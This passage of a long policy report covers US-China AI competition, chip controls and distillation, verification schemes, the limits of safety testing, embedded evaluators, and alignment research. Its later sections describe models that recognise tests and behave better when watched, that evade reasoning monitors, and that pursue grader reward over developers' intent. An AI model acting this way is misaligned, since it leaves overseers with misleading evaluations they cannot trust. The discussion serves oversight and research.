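To estimate the effect of the controls, one would also need to know how much compute China would have had without them. It would probably still have had less than the United States, because American companies had more money to spend on chips. If it would have had a third as much instead of a ninth, the expected lag would have been about four and a half months instead of nine, and the controls would account for the difference. But the one-third is a made-up figure, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real one.

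If Chinese companies had bought many H200 chips after Trump allowed their sale, and their models had then caught up with American ones, that would have been evidence that export controls had been holding them back. They bought few, so the sales provided little evidence either way. Other before-and-after comparisons are almost as hard to interpret because the rules have been repeatedly tightened and loosened, and because Chinese companies also use smuggled and rented chips.

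Compute also doesn't determine which company is ahead. Amazon, which has far more compute than Moonshot can easily get, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Raschka found that Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier on release, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot evidently used its compute better or had outside help.

### Learning from American models

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may help a developer that is short of chips. The developer sends the stronger "teacher" model difficult questions, keeps the good answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The teacher's owner has already provided most of the computing power that went into those answers, so the developer needs fewer chips.

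*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a model from Alibaba. At a hypothetical price of 30 cents each, the 5,000 original answers would have cost $1,500. Officials enforcing export controls on chips would not notice a purchase of that size.

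Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and developers still need chips to train the student model further and to serve customers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. The United States objects mainly to the scale and deception involved. On 23 April the White House accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale, apparently because the laboratories suspected that thousands of fake accounts were collecting answers (Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026)). On 8 September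 three US security agencies named six companies in an advisory, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its own explanation, because the first suggests that enforcement could restore the gap and the second credits Chinese engineers.

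Kimi's 64-day lag is some evidence for the second account. Moonshot would have had only that long to collect answers from Fable 5.1, train on them, test the result and publish it. That is possible for a late stage of training, but a model that good must already have been strong before it was trained on those answers. Moonshot could, however, have trained it on answers from earlier Claude models.

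The borrowing also goes in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. They can do so openly because the Chinese companies have published the weights.

American companies can close suspicious accounts, but they can't refuse to answer difficult questions without losing customers. The participant in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion accepted that the United States probably can't stop distillation completely, and proposed cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power so that they would struggle with the parts of training they can't distil. On this view, chip controls and efforts to limit distillation depend on each other, and distillation is a reason to make the chip controls stricter.

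### Would slowing American companies slow China too?

If Chinese developers depend on American models, the usual argument against slowing down is weaker. Lifland and colleagues write that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. China would therefore slow down too, even without an agreement.

A small model helps to show how much this could achieve. Measure progress in months at the present American pace, so that American companies now advance by one month per month. Let a be the pace Chinese companies could keep up with nothing to copy, G the gap between the two countries, and k the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Then

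Chinese pace = a + k × G.

Suppose the gap is steady at four months. The Chinese pace then equals the American one, so a + 4k = 1. If a is 0.6, k is 0.1. If American companies then stop completely, the Chinese pace on the first day is still 0.6 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, because there is still as much to copy. That pace falls only as the gap closes. The table shows how long Chinese companies take to catch up.

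| Chinese pace with nothing to copy | If American companies stop | If they go half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of today's American pace | 4 months | 8 months |
| 60% | 5 months | 16 months |
| 20% | 8 months | Never; the gap settles at 1.5 months |

The copying argument supports a moderate slowdown much more than a full pause, which it supports only a little unless Chinese companies depend very heavily on American models. If the Chinese pace is 60%, copying doubles the time that American companies could go at half speed before losing their lead.

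The effects of a slowdown also depend on how it is designed. Larsen and Dean's compute cap would move chips from research to serving customers, some of whom may be distillers. Distillers would have worse models to learn from than they would without the cap, but they could query them more. A rule that delayed public release would cut off distillation sooner, but thieves could still target the unreleased models.

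If the argument is right, Chinese models should fall behind in a new skill some months after an American company shuts out most distillers or keeps that skill from the public. Laboratories could also test the argument by training two copies of the same student model, one with American models' outputs and one without, and comparing them. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to test the prediction, and its rivals kept releasing models.

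The longer lag in cyber skills fits the copying argument, since American companies guard those skills more closely than most others. But Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data, and other Chinese companies may also have made cyber skills a lower priority.

Lifland does not think a domestic slowdown would be enough, because he expects alignment to need many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. Parrack is less worried about the research lead and argues that the more important advantage is compute, which increasingly provides extra AI researchers and experiments as models improve. On this view, the United States could give up a few months and still speed up again.

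Parrack considers the serious objection that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. If five American developers equally split US compute, which is nine times China's, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. The US government could let American companies pool their compute in an emergency, but it would need to settle the antitrust questions beforehand.

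### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China recognised the need for official talks about AI in November 2023 and held the first in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. This may be partly because the two sides sent different kinds of delegates. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

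More than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Trump and Xi agreed to start one when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent was to lead the American side at talks in mid-September, the first of Trump's second term devoted only to AI (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

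The clearest results came from the leaders' summit in Washington later that month. Both governments said in written statements that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, if American AI agents broke into a Chinese company during a test and did little damage, it isn't clear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing. If it stayed silent, Chinese officials might take the break-in for a deliberate attack, which is the kind of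 misunderstanding the channel is supposed to prevent.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. What they agreed about AI is much less clear. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account of the meeting, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

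Bessent went further on television the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first phrase covers every decision but the second covers only major actions, which makes a large difference to how a drone can be designed. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

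| Commitment | Form | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments, September | Which incidents count; what each side must disclose |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written statements from both governments, September | What officials may decide there |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, November | Almost everything |
| People involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's interview, November | Which decisions; how anyone would check |

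None of these commitments limits what either country may build. The channel could still lower the risk of war after an AI accident, and it costs little, but its value depends on the officials behind it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process".

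### Why China distrusts the call to slow down

Collins reports that Beijing described the American companies' calls in September as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", although the country that is behind might be expected to welcome a slowdown by the leader. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

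The criticism has some basis. Anthropic has argued that stricter action on chips and distillation could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A Chinese official may see the same company's proposal to slow down as a request that China stay behind permanently. But the criticism has no bearing on whether fast AI development is dangerous, and China's government has agreed to discuss the risks.

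Some Chinese experts don't dismiss those risks either. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the growing number of incidents with frontier AI systems as a reason for talks and thinks the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. An American proposal would be harder to dismiss as a Cold War tactic if it specified what China would gain, such as access to chips in return for accepting inspections.

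### How could each side check the other?

Neither country would accept strict limits on AI if the other could secretly ignore them. An agreement to slow down would therefore need a way to check how many chips each side has, where they are and what they are used for.

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Continuations, a blog that proposes a system modelled on nuclear inspections, points out that advanced chips pass through supply chains with only a few chokepoints. This makes them easier to count than most goods, but small errors could still matter. If a country had 2 million chips and inspectors missed 5% of them, it could hide 100,000. A developer running 100,000 Nvidia H100s at 40% of their maximum speed for 100 days could do a training run of about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three times the threshold in California's SB 53.

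Site inspections would help find hidden chips and confirm what the declared ones are used for. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes routine visits to declared nuclear sites and can ask for access at short notice. If each quarterly round of AI inspections had a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, the chance over a year would be about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), but a 100-day training run might be over after a single round. Inspectors would need tips from staff or intelligence agencies to catch a cheat quickly.

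Reporting of training runs is the hardest part, because the same chips can train a model, serve customers or do safety research. Larsen and Dean designed a scheme for a domestic slowdown that audits how companies divide their compute, and its records could also support a treaty. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the two countries could prevent cheating without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

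This is persuasive for companies everybody knows about, but it does less to rule out a secret government project. Auditors with that much access could also learn methods worth stealing, so both sides would care a great deal about which country the auditors came from.

| Check | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Sales records; US licensing; bills in the Senate to track chips | A count that both countries accept, including chips made in China |
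| Site inspections | US checks on suspected smugglers, with local police | A right to inspect sites in the other country |
| Reports of training runs | Some reporting under EU law; outside evaluators at some American companies | Shared definitions; audited records from both countries |

The existing parts mostly serve American enforcement or domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project has published a much more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. If everyone has the best methods, auditors have fewer secrets to steal, so a country gives up less by accepting inspection. But the leading companies and the US government would have to give away the advantage that export controls are meant to protect.

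### Do controls and talks undermine each other?

Some evidence suggests that diplomacy has weakened the controls. In November, Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides (Tang). If he did hold back for that reason, hopes for a better relationship kept a suspected smuggling route open longer.

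Controls could also weaken diplomacy. Each new restriction gives Chinese officials another reason to believe that American talk of safety is about staying ahead. It also encourages China to make its own chips, which treaty inspectors would find much harder to count than chips from Nvidia.

The opposing view is that a country negotiates better from strength. Anthropic argues that a long American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Bessent said that the understanding about military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, and Bessent was defending his own government's policy. But the argument doesn't depend on their impartiality, because China has more to gain from a deal if the United States has something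 it wants.

The events of November give each view some support. The United States tightened its chip rules on the 16th, and Xi still met Trump warmly on the 19th, so the tighter rules did not prevent talks. But the talks produced no published limit on AI, and they might not have produced one even without the tighter rules.

The controls give China a reason to agree to inspections and a joint limit on training if the United States would relax them in return. If the United States intends to keep them whatever China does, they can only delay China, and the delay lowers risk only if American companies use it to work on safety. Trump has so far treated the American lead as a reason to keep developing AI.

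## Can testing be made reliable, and who can require it?

A slowdown would give companies more time to find out which models are dangerous and to fix them. They mostly find out by testing each model before release. Capability tests measure whether the model can do something harmful, such as help a novice make a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. Alignment tests put the model in a tempting or awkward situation and record whether it lies, cheats or goes beyond its instructions. Testers may also try to provoke bad behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming.

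The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that such tests often fail to predict how a model will perform in real use. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and more than 30 countries and international bodies supported it.

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two properties a safety test needs: reliability, meaning it gives consistent results, and validity, meaning it measures the danger it is supposed to measure. Bathroom scales that always read five kilos light are reliable but not valid. Repeating a test helps only with reliability.

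### Few tests, many uses

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 1 run out of 1,000. A test of 200 runs has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of producing no failures. Customers who run the model 30,000 times can expect about 30. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

A frontier developer could afford that many short runs, though tasks that take an agent several hours would cost much more. But the result would apply only to situations like those in the test. Kasirzadeh points out that testers can't try every input, and that users may give a model inputs quite different from those tested.

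Testing models one at a time can also miss what they do together. Kasirzadeh warned in 2024 that several models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, might exceed it collectively. The collaborating agents in the Hugging Face attack were a small-scale example.

A model's performance also depends on its "harness", the software that lets it act as an agent. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that she also said testing complete agents is expensive and the methods are immature. A developer that tests a model and later improves its harness may therefore be selling a combination it has never tested.

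### A model's best and its worst

Many benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds on a single try, or at least once in several tries. The second measure suits tests for dangerous capabilities, because a terrorist who gets nine useless answers can ask a tenth time. When testing conduct, testers instead need to know how an agent behaves at its worst, because one that respects its limits on nine runs and breaks out on the tenth has failed.

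In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart the best and the worst can be. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, that most people can answer in about a minute. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models every question six times and estimated the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a group's four questions four times.

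| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. On the most generous measure, at least one right answer in 16, every model scored 98.5% or more, so that measure hardly distinguishes the best model from the worst.

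GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly all its questions right every time and a few wrong every time. If its errors had been random, its chance of answering a question correctly all 16 times would have been 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, instead of 92.4%. A tester would therefore learn little by asking it the same question again. Other models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

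Failing one question also barely predicted failure on close variants of it. In most of the groups that gave the 12 best models any trouble, only one question did so. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused hardly any errors. A tester who wrote only those three would have passed nearly every model. Safety testers therefore need to vary their scenarios as well as repeat them.

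Test results also depend on a model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues set Gemini 4 Carbon to reason less, its score on the 16-answer measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, and on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%. A safety test at the most thorough setting may be a poor guide to how the model behaves at the cheaper settings that many customers use.

These percentages don't measure danger. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points, though in many safety tests a refusal is the right answer. People correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried. But a model can repeat a mistake, such as miscounting mugs,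 far more often than a person can, because a company may run it millions of times a day.

### Models that recognise a test

More runs and more varied questions don't help much if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the Report's press release published by AAP, says that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

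Newer models may be getting better at recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes its safety tests, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was in an evaluation. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. If the newer model recognises more of the tests, it could behave worse in use than GPT-6 Astra despite the similar scores.

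A simple formula shows how large this effect could be. Let b be the share of runs in which a model misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real, and r the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in a test it recognises, testers will observe

b × (1 − r).

If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, never misbehaves when it does, and recognises half of all tests, testers see misbehaviour in 2.5% of runs. If a new model recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise the same, they see it in 0.5%. The company could then report a fivefold improvement, although the new model behaves no better when it doesn't recognise a test.

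In the worst case, a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but it can also notice the test and carry on as it would have anyway. Testers detect recognition mainly by reading the model's written reasoning, so they may miss it when the model doesn't mention it. One remedy is to build tests from records of real work, which are harder to tell from real use. Another is to monitor models in real use, both inside the laboratory and after release.

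### When does a test result change anything?

The evaluation gap raises risk only through the decisions people base on test results. The table assumes a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. It shows how the chance that the company releases a dangerous model depends on how good its test is and how often the company acts on the result.

| If the model fails the test, the company | Test catches 60% of dangerous models | Test catches 90% |
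|---|---|---|
| releases it anyway | 10% | 10% |
| holds it back half the time | 7% | 5.5% |
| always holds it back | 4% | 1% |

A better test doesn't reduce risk if the company ignores the results. If a company acts on test results half the time, a duty to act on the old test would cut the risk from 7% to 4%, while the better test without a duty would cut it only to 5.5%. Together, they would reduce the risk far more than either would alone. But a strict duty would also make false alarms more harmful.

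Existing laws that require testing mostly leave the release decision to the company, and in the United States a power to block releases has only been proposed. Unreleased models can also do harm, as one did in the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model used only by the company's staff might also tamper with its successor. To prevent such harm, somebody has to test models during training and have the power to interrupt the training.

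### Who can delay a release?

A company's own safety teams have the best access. They can examine a model throughout its training, talk to the people who built it and repeat a test overnight. They also have the best record of changing a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. But these teams work for the company whose product they test, and its executives can overrule them. Kasirzadeh says developers need to be accountable for false negatives, meaning dangerous models they wrongly class as safe.

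Outside evaluators can publicly say things that employees cannot. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It has also eased its shortage of money by raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what an outsider can add. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

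METR published its review in May, when the model was already in use, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. The review could improve the company's reasoning but could not have delayed the release, even if METR had found the model dangerous.

Outsiders have also led a company to change its internal monitoring of AI agents. In October, METR reported that two outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI has since widened.

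Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for their funding. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has been much smaller. Both examine models with the developers' agreement, and neither has the authority to stop a release. The American centre is also part of the Commerce Department, in an administration that wants the AI industry to grow quickly. Officials can warn ministers or the White House, but this helps only if somebody there is willing to act.

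| Tester | Access | Independence | Staff | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company teams | Fullest | Employees of the developer | As many as the company chooses | They advise; executives decide |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Unpaid by Anthropic, which can end the access | Six people | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with developers | Government body | More than 100 technical staff | None of its own |
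| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement with developers | Part of the Commerce Department | Smaller than the UK's | None of its own |

So the testers who know most about a model are the least free to speak or act against the company's wishes. Governments could give their own institutes more access, or give outsiders who already have access some protection and power.

### Evaluators inside the company

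In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and asked governments to require other frontier developers to do the same.

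The comparison holds for access. A supervisor who works inside a bank all year can notice a problem before it appears in the published accounts. But American bank supervisors act under laws that the bank can't waive, so the bank can't make them leave. They can also demand documents and order the bank to stop an unsafe practice.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the standards for financial auditors, METR might have to recuse itself altogether.

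The objection about authority is the strongest, and more money or staff for METR wouldn't answer it. The objection about social ties is fair but hard to act on quickly, since the people who know enough to assess frontier models have often worked with the people who build them. A government that excluded everyone with such ties would have few competent evaluators left.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had started. The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

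METR published its first big assessment on these terms in November, although the work had begun in August, before Amodei's pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

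METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Until Anthropic gave METR access, outsiders had not been able to make such an estimate from inside a company. The estimate helps people judge how much time is left for testing.

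However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing a way to speed up AI research would itself add to the risk. But redaction also helps a company protect its trade secrets, and readers can't tell which motive decided a particular case. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

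Even with redactions, access can correct what a company tells the public. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it made the company sound further from doubling its research speed than it was.

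OpenAI has given assessors narrower access than Anthropic has. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to check whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

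Under one of those terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. So if an employee describes a worrying shortcut in conversation, Apollo may be unable to report it. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

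Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A law could provide access by giving evaluators a right to stay at developers, and a compulsory levy on developers could fund the evaluators without letting any company withhold its share. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how government could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

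Getting companies to act on the findings is harder. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. They had access and legal powers, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they did not make the bank fix its problems quickly enough. A law could prevent some of this delay by setting the consequence in advance, for example by requiring a training run to stop automatically if evaluators report a serious fault and the company hasn't fixed it within ten days.

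### Does testing give false assurance?

A flawed test might be worse than none if people relax when a model passes it. Kasirzadeh feared that Anthropic's original scale of safety levels, which had no upper limit, would create a false sense of safety by implying that safeguards can always keep up with capabilities. Gyges goes further, writing that presenting METR as a check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

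Voluntary testing could increase risk if it reassures legislators who would otherwise pass a strict law. The usual defense of voluntary testing is that companies would release models without it too, only knowing less about them. This is right about most companies, but it ignores the effect on legislation. Suppose the risk is 10% with no testing, 7% with voluntary testing and 2% under a strict law, and that the law has a 40% chance of passing if there is no voluntary testing. The expected risk without voluntary testing is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8%. If voluntary testing reassured legislators so much that the law had no chance, the risk would be slightly higher, at 7%. If it only halved the law's chances, the risk would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6%, and testing would still be worthwhile.

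At least with these invented numbers, voluntary testing therefore does harm only if it removes nearly all the chance of a much stronger measure. There is little sign of that in 2026. Amodei has asked for a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, and the evaluators' findings have given legislators more reason to act.

Evaluators can also reduce the danger by stating exactly what they tested and found when a model passes. "We found no deception in 5,000 runs of these 40 scenarios" is much harder to mistake for a guarantee than "the model is safe". Apollo's reports on OpenAI will have to list the questions it couldn't assess. In its May review, METR went further, accepting Anthropic's conclusion but rejecting the evidence for it. A company could still quote only the favorable half of such a verdict, so evaluators have good reason to publish the full verdict themselves.

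## What can researchers change?

Alignment researchers try to intervene before a model develops dangerous faults, since finding a fault doesn't remove it. They focus on training, which can reward the wrong thing and lead a model to pursue aims its developers never intended. They now have methods that reduce many of the faults they can measure, but they have made much less progress on faults they can't measure. These methods lower risk only if developers use them.

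### How training spreads unwanted traits

Reinforcement learning can spread habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the probability of that answer. For any trait that one can read off the answer itself, the average level then changes by

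change in trait = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. A trait that tends to appear in rewarded answers therefore spreads, even if it did nothing to earn the reward.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. It follows the hint 40 times and gets 36 right. It ignores the hint 60 times and gets 30 right. If a training step makes every right answer 10% more likely relative to the wrong ones, the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 40% to 40.9%. After 20 steps it reaches about 52%, although the reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

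Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a very small language model. They rewarded only correct answers, varied the share of correct hints from 10% to 90%, and measured how much incorrect hints swayed the model. The equation closely tracked how this influence changed over 100 training steps. In a separate simulation, a trait absent from every answer at the start could not spread, however well it would have matched the reward.

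This suggests that researchers could intervene before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise argues that a model's traits at that point affect which ones the training amplifies.

### Models that aim for the reward itself

One trait that could spread this way is attention to the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work in training. When a model expects the grader to reward what its developers want, it will behave the same whether it is following the developers' wishes or seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell which it is doing by changing what it believes about its grader.

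Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and transcripts, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then got a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The more their behaviour differed, the more it depended on what each copy believed the grader would reward.

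The documents had to give the two parties opposite preferences. In preliminary trials that described only one party, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

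Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. Its honesty evidently depended on what it expected to be rewarded, much more than it had earlier in the run. The researchers found a similar upward trend for harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use, when they averaged results over 14 sets of coding tasks. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

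The experiment used versions of o3 without the safety training that OpenAI's released version had. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency elsewhere. Anthropic found internal traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one attempt, made during a training course, and Olmo's training may have been much lighter than o3's. Still, some ways of training capable models may avoid the problem.

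### Why more varied training may not help

Researchers usually correct a model's bad habit by adding training tasks on which the habit fails. This works badly against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new tasks too, leaving training with nothing to penalise.

More varied training could even make things worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

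Suppose a developer runs a million training attempts. If they are split evenly across 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 100,000 attempts; with 10,000 kinds, that falls to 100. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all million attempts, however many kinds there are. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking similarly came to dominate when there was enough variety, even if it had been very unlikely at the start.

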